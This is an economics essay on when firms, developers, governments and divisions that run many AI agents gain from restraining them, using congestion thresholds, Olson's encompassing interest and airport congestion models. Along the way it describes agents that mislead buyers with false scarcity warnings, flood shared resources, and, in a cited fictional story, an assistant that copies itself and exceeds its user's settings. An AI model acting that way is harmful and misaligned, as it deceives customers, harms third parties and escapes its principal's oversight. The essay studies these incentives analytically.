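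Schelling also describes a harbour where the coalition needed grows faster than the number of shipowners. The harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels are out at once. If 90 of 100 owners agree to sail only a third of the time, they have 30 vessels out at once, and the other ten owners bring the total to the limit of 40. With 120 owners, all 120 would have to take part, so adding 20 owners raises the coalition needed by 30.

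### How the threshold moves with gain and harm

A principal may be large enough to restrain one kind of behaviour but not another. The next table uses the same six unequal companies and €10 of harm, and varies only the gain from an aggressive agent.

| Gain per aggressive agent (€) | Threshold share | Companies that restrain their agents | Total if all were aggressive (€) | Total as the companies choose (€) |
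|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8% | All six | −920 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 12% | The three largest | −880 | −264 |
| 2 | 20% | The largest | −800 | −480 |
| 5 | 50% | None | −500 | −500 |

As a principal's exposure share rises, self-interest first rules out the conduct that does the most damage per euro gained. A principal with exposure share *s* will run an aggressive agent only if the harm *h* is less than *g*/*s*, where *g* is its gain. For each euro gained, the limit is €2.50 of damage at a 40 per cent share, €10 at 10 per cent and €100 at 1 per cent. Even a fairly small principal therefore has reason to avoid extreme damage for a trivial gain, while a very large one may still do harm that moderately exceeds its profit.

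Olson noticed the same arithmetic in farm tenancies where the tenant buys the fertilizer and gives the landlord an agreed share of the crop. A tenant who keeps half the crop will spend another euro on fertilizer only if it adds at least two euros to the harvest. The farm therefore gets too little fertilizer, and Olson suggests such arrangements may help explain why farming in some regions did not become efficient without land reform.

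A small share of the benefit is enough when the cost is very low relative to the total benefit. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) describes a hypothetical neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close. The closure would reduce the value of each home by an average of $20,000, or $20 million in total, and a lawyer could prevent it for $100,000. Hiring the lawyer alone is therefore worthwhile only for an owner who would bear more than half of 1 per cent of the loss. An owner with one home would bear a tenth of 1 per cent and would not pay the lawyer alone. A developer about to sell 50 new houses would bear 5 per cent, and would pay the whole fee to avoid losing $1 million.

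Aggressive AI agents may not offer such favourable ratios. Sol's results in the CEO Arena simulation would put the threshold near 60 per cent, so even a principal that bore half the harm would choose aggression. But these results come from only three runs of an artificial market, so they are a poor guide to the usual threshold.

### When each aggressive agent does more harm than the last

Harm from congestion rarely grows in proportion to the number of aggressive agents, though the example has assumed so until now. A booking site can absorb a few floods of requests but slows badly as they multiply. Suppose the total daily harm in euros is the square of the number of aggressive agents, divided by ten. A hundred of them still do €1,000 of harm a day, but the first few add very little and each later one adds more. The threshold share therefore depends on how many agents are already aggressive.

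| Aggressive agents | Harm added by the last one (€) | Threshold share for restraining it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | No principal is large enough |
| 25 | 4.90 | 41% |
| 60 | 11.90 | 17% |
| 100 | 19.90 | 10% |

The tenth agent does less than €2 of harm and earns €2, so stopping it would be a waste. Schelling similarly argues that the best number of people to vaccinate against smallpox is probably lower than the whole population.

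With the same six companies, the largest still restrains all 40 of its agents if everyone else is aggressive, because its first aggressive agent would add €12.10 of harm, of which the company would bear €4.84. But if all the others held back, it would run 25 aggressive agents and 15 cooperative ones. Full restraint is therefore no longer its dominant choice, only its best response to others' aggression. Schelling lists four possible relations between two equal blocs. In this one, each bloc prefers to do the opposite of the other, and he notes that it is the only one in which a bloc gains by splitting its members between the two options. A smaller principal that understands this has a reason to be aggressive first.

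Nevertheless, the largest company's restraint now raises the total payoff from −800 to −240, compared with only −480 before. The two medium-sized companies bear too little of the harm to hold back their own agents, so 60 agents remain aggressive, as before. But the 40 agents that the largest company holds back would have caused €640 of the €1,000 of harm.

Agreement between the medium-sized companies, however, becomes harder. Once the largest company has eased the congestion, each can add its own aggressive agents with little harm to itself. If both hold back, each gets −€13.50 a day, but a company that defects gets about −€0.40. Defecting therefore gains it roughly €13 a day until the other company notices, and retaliation then costs it only €10.50 a day. When harms added up, the gain was €7.50 a day and the loss from retaliation was €15.

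The order in which companies act also begins to matter. Oliver and colleagues analyse groups whose members take turns contributing, each seeing what others have already contributed. They find that when the first contributions achieve the most, as restraint does on a badly congested site, total contributions can be greatest if the least interested members go first. Suppose all 100 agents are aggressive and the two medium-sized companies move before the largest. The site is so slow that each gains by withdrawing its 15 agents. The largest then withdraws its 40, leaving 30 aggressive agents and a total payoff of −30. If the largest moves first, its withdrawal makes the site tolerable, so the others do nothing and 60 aggressive agents remain.

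A medium-sized company that foresees this will wait for the largest to act first, and Oliver and colleagues expect such situations to produce strategic gaming. AI agents probably make the problem worse, because a company can change its agents' instructions back as soon as a larger rival has relieved the congestion, whereas it can't recover money paid to a lawyer.

Harm can also level off. Suppose each aggressive agent does €10 of damage until there are 60 of them, when the site stops working and further requests do no more harm. If the other companies' 60 agents are already aggressive, the largest company prevents no damage by using cooperative ones. It loses €240 with cooperative agents and €160 with aggressive ones, so it chooses aggression even though its share is twice the original threshold. Schelling gives the example of whaling, where whalers who show restraint will be no better off,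 however many of them there are, if enough others hunt without limit.

A coalition on the broken site needs more than 60 per cent of the agents before its members gain, because the first 40 withdrawals achieve nothing. The largest company could exceed that share by joining with both medium-sized ones, with one of them and a company with 10 agents, or with all three of the smallest. Oliver and colleagues consider contracts the most suitable remedy when early contributions do little and later ones do a lot. That applies here, because no company would want to hold back until it knew that enough others were bound to do the same.

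## Which harms come back to the principal?

On the booking site, a company with 40 of the 100 agents bore 40 per cent of the damage from each aggressive one. In most settings, a company's share of the agents matches its share of the harm less closely. Suppose a debt collector runs 40 per cent of the AI agents that phone people about unpaid bills, and sets them to call at midnight. The calls wake people outside the firm, so its deployment share is 40 per cent but its exposure share is close to zero. It therefore has no more reason to hold back than a firm with one agent.

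A principal can also bear more of the harm than its share of agents would suggest. A marketplace may run only 2 per cent of the selling agents on its own site while taking a commission on every sale. If one of its agents drives buyers away, the marketplace loses commissions on other sellers' trade as well as its own sales. In the rule *s* > *g*/*h*, *s* is the exposure share, so running more agents strengthens the case for restraint only where it raises that share.

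Exposure can also vary widely among agents in a single market. When Sol replaced the rule-based manager in *CEO Arena*, one of its seven rivals, Sonnet, lost $196,000, while the other six had a combined net loss of only about $26,000. A principal that owned Sol's and Sonnet's companies, a quarter of the market, would have gained $132,000 through Sol and lost $196,000 through Sonnet, so it would have done better with the rule-based manager. If it had owned one of the other six companies instead of Sonnet's, it would have lost only about $4,000 on average through that company, so it would have done better with Sol. Three runs are too few to make these figures reliable, but they illustrate how a principal's choice of agent can depend on which competitor the agent hurts.

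### When a principal's agents meet each other

Agents often deal with each other in pairs, for instance to agree a price or a delivery slot. Suppose an aggressive agent gains €2 for its principal in each meeting and costs the other side €10. If agents meet at random, the chance that both belong to the same principal is about that principal's deployment share. A company with 40 of the 100 agents therefore expects to lose about €4 through its own agents for every €2 it gains. (The exact chance is 39.4 per cent, because 39 of the 99 agents that each one can meet belong to the same company.) The threshold share is 20 per cent, as it was for congestion.

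The average exposure share across all agents is the probability that a randomly chosen agent meets one belonging to the same company. The probability that the chosen agent belongs to a given company is that company's share of the agents, and the probability that the agent it meets also belongs to that company is the same, so the average is the sum of the squared shares. For companies with 40, 15, 15, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the agents, it is 0.16 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.235. Economists use the same sum to measure how concentrated a market is.

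The average share, with each company weighted by its own share, is a poor guide to how much restraint to expect. If companies restrain their agents only when their share is at least 20 per cent, then five companies with 19 per cent each and one with 5 per cent will show no restraint, although their average is 0.183. One company with 40 per cent and 60 companies with 1 per cent each have a lower average, 0.166, but the largest company does restrain its agents.

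Meetings between agents are also rarely random. A travel company's agents haggle with hotels' agents, so the company could run nearly all the buying agents in a city without any of them meeting each other. When a company's agents do meet, they may recognize each other by an account number or a digital key. The company can then tell them to cooperate with each other and be aggressive towards everyone else, so that it again bears none of the harm. It cannot aim a flood of requests to a booking site in this way. A principal's size is therefore better protection against harms that spread to everyone than against harms that an agent can direct at a chosen victim.

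### Customers, users and fees

A principal may lose future business from customers its agent misleads. The best evidence on the size of this loss comes from finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured how share prices moved when British regulators announced penalties against firms. British regulators make a single public announcement in each case, which includes the full legal penalty, so the fall in a firm's market value beyond that penalty can serve as an estimate of lost reputation. The paper found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines.

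But this applied only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. Harm to third parties brought no such loss, and in an earlier version of the study fines for it had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on share prices. This fits the argument well, because people who never dealt with the firm have no business to take elsewhere. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should set much higher penalties for harm to third parties.

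The study covers only firms that financial regulators caught, so we cannot learn from it what misconduct costs when nobody finds out. It also measures the firm's loss, which may differ from the harm to the victims. A customer who moves to a rival may be barely worse off, while the firm loses years of revenue. A principal can therefore lose more than *h*, in which case even a tiny firm has reason to treat its customers well.

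Companies seem cautious about agents that deal with the public. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the outward-facing agents now in use as narrow and subject to strict guardrails, and notes that the organizations deploying them bear reputational risk. It is hard to say how much of this caution comes from concern for customers and how much from doubt about whether the agents work.

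Aggressive agents harm a platform mainly by reducing its fees. Suppose a marketplace charges 15 per cent, and one of its own selling agents falsely warns that stock is running out. The warnings earn the marketplace an extra €10 but drive away buyers who would have spent €100 with other sellers. The marketplace loses €15 in fees, and those sellers lose the €20 they would have kept after fees and costs. Leaving aside what the buyers lose, the total harm is €35. The marketplace bears 43 per cent of it, though it runs only 2 per cent of the agents. That share is above the threshold of 10/35, or 29 per cent, so the marketplace does better with a cooperative agent.

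This works only if the buyers leave the site. If they buy from another seller on the same site, the marketplace still collects its 15 per cent and has no reason to object. Buyers may also complain but stay if they have no other site to use. A dominant platform may therefore have less to fear from its users' anger than a small one, contrary to the size argument.

### Rulers, majorities and the tax base

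Governments are exposed to harm more broadly than any company, because they tax nearly everyone. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, calls such a broad stake an *encompassing interest*. He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily and suppressed roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out gets a share of whatever his victims produce in future, so he leaves them enough to make production worthwhile and even pays for public order.

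Olson calculates that an autocrat who receives a third of national income in taxes will stop increasing his take when the last dollar of it reduces national income by three dollars, because one of those three would have been his. In general, a ruling interest stops taking more when the country's loss per dollar gained equals the reciprocal of the interest's share of national income. A majority that earns three-fifths of the country's income and transfers another fifth to itself has a share of four-fifths, so it stops at a loss of $1.25. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until the country loses at least $100 for each dollar the lobby wins.

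The reciprocal rule is the same as the limit *g*/*s* on the harm a principal will do for a given gain. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, add that a majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself. They call such a majority's interest "super-encompassing".

A tax office might use an AI agent to press small firms for disputed sums. If the government takes 40 per cent of national income, it bears 40 per cent of any fall in the firms' earnings. If each extra euro the agent collects makes firms earn €4 less, the government loses €1.60 to gain €1, so it does better with a gentler agent. If firms earn only €2 less, it loses 80 cents and keeps the aggressive one.

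Much harm also falls outside a government's tax base. If a government's agent breaks into a foreign company's network, it reduces another country's income, and the first government suffers only if someone retaliates. Wrongful surveillance may cost the treasury nothing. An autocrat's encompassing interest doesn't make him kind. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, and notes that the same self-interest leads the autocrat to extract as much as he can from his subjects.

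Olson also applied the idea to private organizations. Sweden did not seem to fit his theory that lobbies slow growth, because its lobbies survived when it stayed out of the Second World War, yet it grew well afterwards. According to Econlib, he answered that practically all of Sweden's unionized manual workers belonged to one organization, which was broad enough to take account of the damage that narrow demands would do. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if he had measured the breadth of organizations in many countries before looking at their growth.

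Some losses would reach everybody. In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI agents divert resources from productive work, which raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. No principal asked for this diversion, but each would bear the loss roughly in proportion to its share of the economy, so an investor who owned a twentieth of the economy would bear about a twentieth of the loss. The paper discusses whether private investors might overlook part of such losses, and whether a government could do better by curbing investment in AI. A government that collects 40 per cent of income has a much larger stake than almost any investor, but if it counted only its own lost revenue, it would still ignore more than half of the loss.

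### Damages, and finding out who did it

Courts can make a principal of any size bear the harm its agent causes. If the diner whose agent held four tables had to pay the full €60, her exposure share would be 100 per cent, even though she is one diner in 10,000. In practice many claims fail, and the principal's size matters in those cases.

Damages can lead medium-sized principals to prefer restraint even when victims rarely recover them. In the booking-site example, the threshold is 20 per cent. If victims can identify the principal behind an aggressive agent in one case out of ten, and then recover exactly what they lost, a very small principal bears only about 10 per cent of the harm, so it still chooses aggression. But a company with 15 of the 100 agents already bears 15 per cent of the harm directly. Damages to the others add a tenth of the remaining 85 per cent, or 8.5 points, which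 brings its total to 23.5 per cent and takes it past the threshold. In general, a company's total exposure is *s* + *p*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the harm it bears directly and *p* is the proportion of cases in which damages are paid. When *p* is one in ten, a company needs a direct share of only about 11 per cent to prefer restraint.

Raising *p* may be difficult. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that nobody can internalize a harm unless someone can trace it to an actor. In its example, an agent's harmful order has five joint causes: a vendor's web page, the search step that fetched it, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to buy things, and the review cycle that let the order repeat. Without a record that links each decision to the action that followed, a court cannot divide the blame. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*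 (2026) adds that attribution becomes harder when groups of agents coordinate or collude.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents, which use an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The mapping service says it only passes on data from users. The other systems report that they stayed within the man's settings. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

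The story is fiction, but it shows how damages differ from the other kinds of exposure. Arbel and his co-authors point out that everyone who makes or uses an AI agent risks being held liable, and so would prefer, other things being equal, that its acts be hard to trace. They expect some to hide behind large numbers of agents, much as people hide behind chains of subsidiaries. A company can thus reduce its exposure to damages without reducing the harm. It cannot do this when its own agents slow down a site it depends on, because it bears the loss whether or not anybody knows the cause.

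Even so, the principal itself has to know the cause before it will change anything. This is easier for large principals. A company with 40 of the 100 agents can switch them off for a day and see whether the site gets faster, while a company with one agent would notice no difference. Large companies are also easier to sue. Arbel and his co-authors list principals who are abroad, dead, hard to find or too poor to pay, and most of these obstacles protect small principals more than large ones.

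One proposal is for AI agents to act through a new kind of registered company, the "A-corp", with identifiable human owners. Every action would carry a digital certificate that could be traced to those owners. How much this raised their exposure would depend on how much they could lose. If they could lose only what each A-corp held, as is usual for shareholders in a company, a large principal might spread its agents over many A-corps with little money in them to limit its losses.

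Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that penalizing the agents themselves would work, because an AI agent does not by default care about money, freedom or reputation. Giving it such concerns would also create conflicts between its interests and its principal's. Arbel and his co-authors are more hopeful, since an agent needs computing power and money for nearly any goal, and the threat of losing them might influence it. They think penalties on the agent are necessary because principals often cannot foresee or watch what their agents do. That is a problem for the size argument too, because a principal with every reason to want a cooperative agent may still get a harmful one. Kolt notes that this often results from incompetence, which no choice of settings is sure to prevent.

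### Who chooses the settings?

So far, the principal has been a single decision maker. But when people talk about one company running much of the market for AI agents, they often mean a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose model millions of customers use for their own purposes. Those customers give the instructions, and each bears only a tiny share of the harm.

Suppose one developer supplies 40 of the booking site's 100 agents, each to a different user. A user who makes her agent aggressive gains €2 and bears 10 cents of the damage, so all 40 do it. If the developer instead builds in a limit on requests that no user can remove, each user gives up €2 and avoids €4 of slowdown. The size argument applies to the limit, because one decision covers 40 agents, but not to anything the users decide. Even if a single developer supplied a market of a million users, each user who was free to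 choose her agent's behavior would be a small principal for this purpose.

The developer also has weaker reasons to impose the limit than a company that runs 40 agents for itself. The developer earns money from subscriptions, so it gains from a faster site only if its users will pay more or stay longer. Users may instead leave, because one who moves to a rival product without the limit gains €2 and loses just 10 cents from the slowdown she adds. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can set limits for every user, but one that publishes the model for anyone to run and alter gives up most of that control.

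There may also be another company in between. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes specialist suppliers that provide agents as a service, often with engineers who tailor them to the client. If a supplier uses the same settings for hundreds of client firms, its choice affects more agents than any one client's does. But if each client can ask for a more aggressive version, the supplier's size matters little.

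Clients may well ask for aggressive agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites Schelling's insight that people can gain by sending someone with different incentives to bargain for them. They often want a delegate who is less desperate for a deal than they are. In practice, a principal can instil only some preferences in a human delegate. A user who can type instructions to an AI agent faces fewer limits, so AI agents may bargain harder than the people they represent.

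Kolt approaches the same problem through the law of agency, which expects an agent to be loyal to its principal. For-profit companies build most AI agents, so users cannot assume that the agents serve only them. Perfect loyalty to the user would not solve the problem either. Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online shop and serves its owner's interest by charging some customers unfairly or buying goods that do great environmental damage. He argues that agents should serve a wider range of interests. Building such agents could also be good business for a developer that bears the harm, but only in the settings it controls.

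### When the harm lands in another department

A large company may look like one principal from outside but contain many choosers. If the company with 40 agents lets four divisions choose the settings for ten agents each, and judges each division by its own results, a division counts only €1 of the damage from an aggressive agent. The division gains €2 from that agent's aggression, so it chooses aggression, as an independent company with ten agents would. The company as a whole loses a net €2 on each agent.

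The division between choosers may go further. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents working for different people in the same organization can run into each other through shared documents, calendars and code. An assistant that fills colleagues' calendars to get its user the best meeting times does nearly all its harm inside the company, so the company's exposure share is close to 100 per cent, but the employee who gave the instruction may bear almost none of the harm.

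Companies can fix this more easily than markets can. Head office can impose one setting on every division, or charge each division for the trouble it causes the others, and neither step needs an agreement between rivals. But head office has to know what the divisions' agents are doing, and Kolt expects monitoring to be expensive when agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Using other AI agents as monitors might help, though they can fail in the same ways. Nobody seems to have compared the settings that divisions choose with those that would suit the whole company, so it is also unclear how often the problem occurs.

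Delay can also separate the person who chooses the agent from the one who bears the loss. Suppose the 40-agent company gains €2 from an aggressive agent now but bears the €4 loss three years later, perhaps because customers take that long to give up on the site. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the loss is equivalent to about €3 today, so the company should still prefer restraint. But a manager who has an even chance of leaving before then, and ignores losses after leaving, counts it as only about €1.50 and chooses the aggressive agent.

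Olson thought the same about rulers. An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, so he behaves like a roving bandit however large his domain. Olson suggests that subjects therefore have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". He concedes that elected leaders may have even shorter horizons, but in a secure democracy courts that outlast them protect property and contracts. A company could likewise hold back part of a manager's bonus until the harm has had time to appear, but that would help only if the company could still tell which agents had caused the harm and who had chosen their settings.

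## Can smaller principals undo a large one's restraint?

When the largest company on the booking site restrained its 40 agents, the smaller companies' 60 agents did no more damage than before, because they were all aggressive already and their owners had no others to add. But software is easy to copy, and if a faster site had made it worthwhile to run more agents, the smaller companies might have added 40 of their own. The largest company would then have given up its gains for nothing.

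Whether this happens depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an AI agent runs a factory's generators and picks the dirtier of two fuels because it is cheaper. The saving is the same however dirty the air already is. If a large manufacturer switches to the cleaner fuel, other factories have no new reason to pollute, and the air stays cleaner by the full amount. Harms like this are additive, and the gain from causing them does not depend on what other agents do either. (Even here, the switch could make the dirty fuel cheaper and tempt others to burn more of it.)

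Crowding works differently, because a shared resource becomes less useful as more agents use it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice on a single server. Each agent's requests are reasonable, but together they exceed the server's limit. If the video agent's owner cuts its requests, the server speeds up. The other four agents then gain more from sending extra requests, and they can use up the capacity that was freed.

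### Two rivals who ignore each other's reactions

Economists have worked out this problem most fully for airports, where each flight on a busy runway delays the rest. Some thought that a dominant airline would limit the delays it causes to its own flights. Others thought it would not bother, because smaller airlines would fill any gap it left. Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports*, showed that both views follow from one simple model, under different assumptions about how the airlines react to each other. (The evidence from real airports is mixed.)

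Passengers in the model will pay a fixed amount for a trip, counting both the fare and the nuisance of delay. When delays grow, an airline must therefore cut fares, and its operating costs rise. Let *v* be what a flight would earn without congestion, *F* the total number of flights, and *c* the congestion cost per flight, which rises with *F*. An airline with *f* flights earns *f*(*v* − *c*).

An extra flight costs *c* and raises the cost of every flight by a small amount, *c*′. For the two airlines together, flights are worth adding until *v* = *c* + *Fc*′. In what economists call Cournot competition, each airline takes its rival's schedule as given and stops at *v* = *c* + *fc*′. It counts the delay to its own *f* flights but not to its rival's, so two equal airlines each count half of the harm.

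The same reasoning applies to two travel companies whose agents query one fare database. Suppose each unit of use, say a thousand queries a minute, has a net value to its user of 12 minus the two companies' total use. A total of 6 units would be best for the companies together, since each unit would net 6, for 36 overall. But each company uses 4 units. If the other company uses 4, its own 4 units net 4 each, or 16, while either 3 or 5 units would net it only 15. Total use is therefore 8, and the combined net value is 32.

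This agrees with the threshold rule. When total use is 8, a little more use gains its user 4 per unit and harms all the users by a combined 8 per unit. The threshold share is therefore one half, which is exactly each company's share.

### A leader and one follower

If one company cut its use, the other would increase its own, but neither takes this into account. In this example, a company does best by using half of what its rival leaves of the 12. If one cut its use from 4 to 2, the other would raise its use from 4 to 5.

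Brueckner and Van Dender next suppose that one airline sets its schedule first and foresees the other's reaction (a Stackelberg leader). If the follower fills a fraction λ of any cut the leader makes, the leader stops adding flights when *v* = *c* + *fc*′(1 − λ). The leader still cares about delays to its own flights, but only about the part that a cut would remove.

They prove that λ is at least a half and less than 1. If the follower replaced every flight the leader cut, congestion would return to its original level, but would now delay more of the follower's own flights, so the follower stops earlier. When congestion costs rise in a straight line, as in the example, it replaces half of the cut. When they rise ever more steeply, the leader's cut also reduces the damage that each further flight does, so the follower replaces more than half.

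In the numerical example, the leader uses 6 units and the follower 3, for a total of 9. Each unit nets 3, so the leader gets 18 and the follower 9, or 27 together. Foresight makes the leader more aggressive than an ordinary rival, at the follower's expense. If the follower's use were fixed at 3 units, the leader would do better to cut back to 4.5.

The threshold rule therefore needs a correction when others can increase their use in response to a cut. The leader here bears two-thirds of the harm from extra use, and the threshold share is only a third (a gain of 3 against a harm of 9). Under the original rule it would cut back, but it doesn't, because the follower would replace half of any cut. The corrected rule multiplies the leader's share of the harm (*s*) by the fraction of a cut that others don't replace (1 − λ). Here that gives 2/3 × 1/2, or exactly a third, which only equals the threshold.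 The leader benefits from restraint if *s*(1 − λ) > *g*/*h*, where *g* is the gain from extra use and *h* is the harm.

A concierge company would be in the leader's position if it built a fixed number of booking attempts into a product that it rarely updated, while a rival adjusted its own agents every day. It would choose a high number, knowing that the rival would then make fewer attempts. The leader doesn't have to be large to begin with, since the two airlines in the model start out identical and one ends up larger because it moves first.

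### A fringe that fills every gap

The result is strongest when the leader faces a *fringe*, meaning many small principals who each ignore their own effect on the total. Each adds use whenever a unit brings in more than it costs, so together they expand until *v* = *c*. In the example, this happens at a total of 12, so if the leader cuts its use from 6 to 2, the fringe raises its use from 6 to 10. Here λ is 1, so the leader has no reason to count even the harm to itself.

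| Who uses the resource | Total use | Net value per unit | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One principal, or perfect cooperation | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Two equal rivals | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| A leader and one follower | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| A leader and a fringe | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Brueckner and Van Dender show that the offset remains complete when several large airlines operate alongside a fringe, and also when fewer flights would raise fares. They add that an airline can be large elsewhere but belong to the fringe at an airport where it has only a few flights. A multinational bank with three agents on a booking site would likewise belong to the fringe there.

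Automated bidding on blockchains is close to this case. A blockchain is a shared ledger with a limited capacity for computation, measured in units called gas, and trading bots compete to exploit price differences on it. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) describes how bots on fast, cheap networks submit masses of speculative transactions and learn whether a trade is profitable only when the transaction runs. Few of these transactions result in a trade, but at times they use more than half of the gas on major rollups, which are networks built to take load off a main blockchain such as Ethereum.

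Adding capacity to such a network has the same effect as one trader withdrawing, because both leave room. Between November 2024 and February 2025, bots consumed nearly all of the capacity that one rollup, Base, had added, according to MEXC's summary of research by the blockchain organization Flashbots. The bots pay little for what they use. Flashbots' *MEV and The Limits of Scaling* puts their share of fees at under a tenth across several rollups, while *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* puts it at under a quarter. Estimates of how much capacity the bots take up also differ. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, a summary of the study by Wang and colleagues, puts their share at around a fourth of the gas on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. These bots don't necessarily use language models, and Base's expansion is a single case. But a trader who ran a third of the bots and suffered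 from the congestion would have had little reason to hold back.

### How complete is the offset?

Brueckner and Van Dender themselves doubt whether a real fringe would behave like this. Its members would each have to be small enough to ignore congestion, yet together be able to replace whatever a large airline withdrew. An airline also needs aircraft and crews to fill a gap.

The doubt is weaker for AI agents, because a principal with only one agent can still use a resource very heavily. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* reports that Kiruba Shankar, an entrepreneur who wanted one airline ticket, had the coding agent Claude Code collect 881,076 fare options from Etihad's website. He had almost no stake in how well the site worked for anyone else.

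But the fringe's demand may be limited. Most people want only one dinner a night, however quickly the booking site responds. Suppose the fringe in the example can never use more than 4 units. The leader then also uses 4, and the total of 8 has a net value of 32, the same as with two equal rivals. If the fringe can use up to 8 units, the leader uses 2, and the total of 10 has a net value of 20. The leader's restraint becomes pointless only when the fringe could fill the resource by itself.

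The fringe also only partly offsets the leader's restraint when it offers something different from the leader. So far, the two airlines' seats have been interchangeable. If the fringe serves passengers with different needs, each extra flight has to attract people less eager to travel, and the fringe stops adding flights before it has replaced all those the leader withdrew. In the numerical example, suppose the fringe's first unit is still worth 12 but each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. When the leader withdraws two units, the fringe adds only one. The leader chooses 6, the fringe chooses 3, and total use is 9 instead of 12.

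This might describe a laboratory whose agents share a scientific database with students' agents. If the laboratory holds back, the students' agents will search more, but only while further searches still help a student. Two shopping assistants that look up the same prices are much closer substitutes. Brueckner and Van Dender think airline seats are close substitutes too, although frequent-flier programmes give passengers a reason to stay with one airline.

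*Market structure and internalization of congestion in air transportation* (Van Dender, 2007) reached a similar result for two large carriers that share an airport with low-cost airlines. The large carriers' restraint is "partly undone", more so when demand for low-cost flights responds strongly to delays and fares. Van Dender notes that the remaining restraint depends on the large carriers competing over how many passengers they carry. If they compete by setting fares instead, they ignore all the delay passengers suffer.

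A large principal can also spread its use over time. In Silva, Verhoef and van den Berg (2012), *Airlines' Strategic Interactions and Airport Pricing in a Dynamic Bottleneck Model*, flights queue for the runway, and everyone would like to land at the same moment. A monopoly airline would spread out its flights so that no queue formed. With a fringe present, queuing continues at the busiest time, and the leader has to decide how many flights to move to the quieter edges of the peak. The share it moves is

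(*b* − *e*)/(*b* + *q*).

Here *b* is the revenue that one of the leader's flights loses when the leader adds another, *e* is the revenue it loses when the fringe adds one, and *q* is the extra scheduling cost at the edges of the peak when the peak has to fit one more flight. If *b* is 3 and *e* and *q* are both 1, the leader moves half of its flights. If the two services are perfect substitutes, *b* equals *e* and the leader moves none, because the fringe would take every landing time the leader gave up. A travel company deciding whether to run its price checks at night would face the same choice.

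### Do AI agents fill the room that others leave?

The models assume that users notice when a resource becomes less crowded and use more of it. Some automated systems do this, including AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. According to an account relayed by the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, which follows research policy, these crawlers take every connection a server offers and send more requests when capacity increases.

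These crawlers mostly belong to a few large companies. The network company Fastly attributed 52 per cent of AI crawler requests between April and July 2025 to Meta, 23 per cent to Google and 20 per cent to OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI crawlers can overload servers*. If Meta cut back, it would face two sizeable rivals and hardly any fringe, so the model of a few rivals fits better. But much of the harm falls on the websites, so Meta's share of requests is a poor guide to how much of the harm it bears.

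Experiments with language models give some evidence that available capacity can go unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of agents send jobs to two simulated servers with limited capacity. After the capacity changed, the agents shared evidence of how much was available, but with all five models tested, the groups still left some of it unused.

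Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found something similar. Seven tiny language models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. In a version where the models formed factions, only three or four tried to use it on average, even when it had room for more. But these models were predicting the next number in a list, and were far weaker than the agents companies now deploy.

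In both experiments, the agents seem to have failed to coordinate rather than chosen restraint. A company losing money on idle capacity would have reason to adjust its agents until they used it. The experiments therefore suggest that smaller principals may offset a large one's restraint only slowly or partially at first. The large principal could then gain something from holding back, but probably not for long.

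Restraint might even persuade others to hold back. Economists have debated this for greenhouse gases. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor) describes the standard expectation that countries outside a climate agreement will emit more as its members emit less. *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) models a case with the opposite result, in which each country knows how badly pollution hurts it but the others don't. A country that makes a costly cut before negotiations can show that its damage is high, which leads the others to accept deeper cuts in the agreement.

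A large company might likewise slow down its own agents before an industry meeting on query limits, to show how much it has at stake. The slowdown would have to be expensive enough that a company with little at stake would not imitate it. The other parties would also have to negotiate and keep to what they agree. A few large rivals might meet these conditions, but thousands of small users would not, because they never negotiate.

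### Losing customers through restraint

When the leader cut its use from 6 to 2 with a fringe present, its share of all use fell from a half to a sixth, and its exposure to any further harm fell too. Something similar can happen even when harms are additive, if a principal's restraint drives away its customers.

Suppose that each of the 40 agents run by the largest company on the booking site serves one customer. Rivals' aggressive agents get better results, so in each period a tenth of the company's remaining customers move to companies too small to restrain their agents. The threshold share is still 20 per cent. The company's share falls from 40 per cent to 36 per cent after one period and 21.3 per cent after six. In the seventh period it drops to 19.1 per cent, and the company now does better with aggressive agents.

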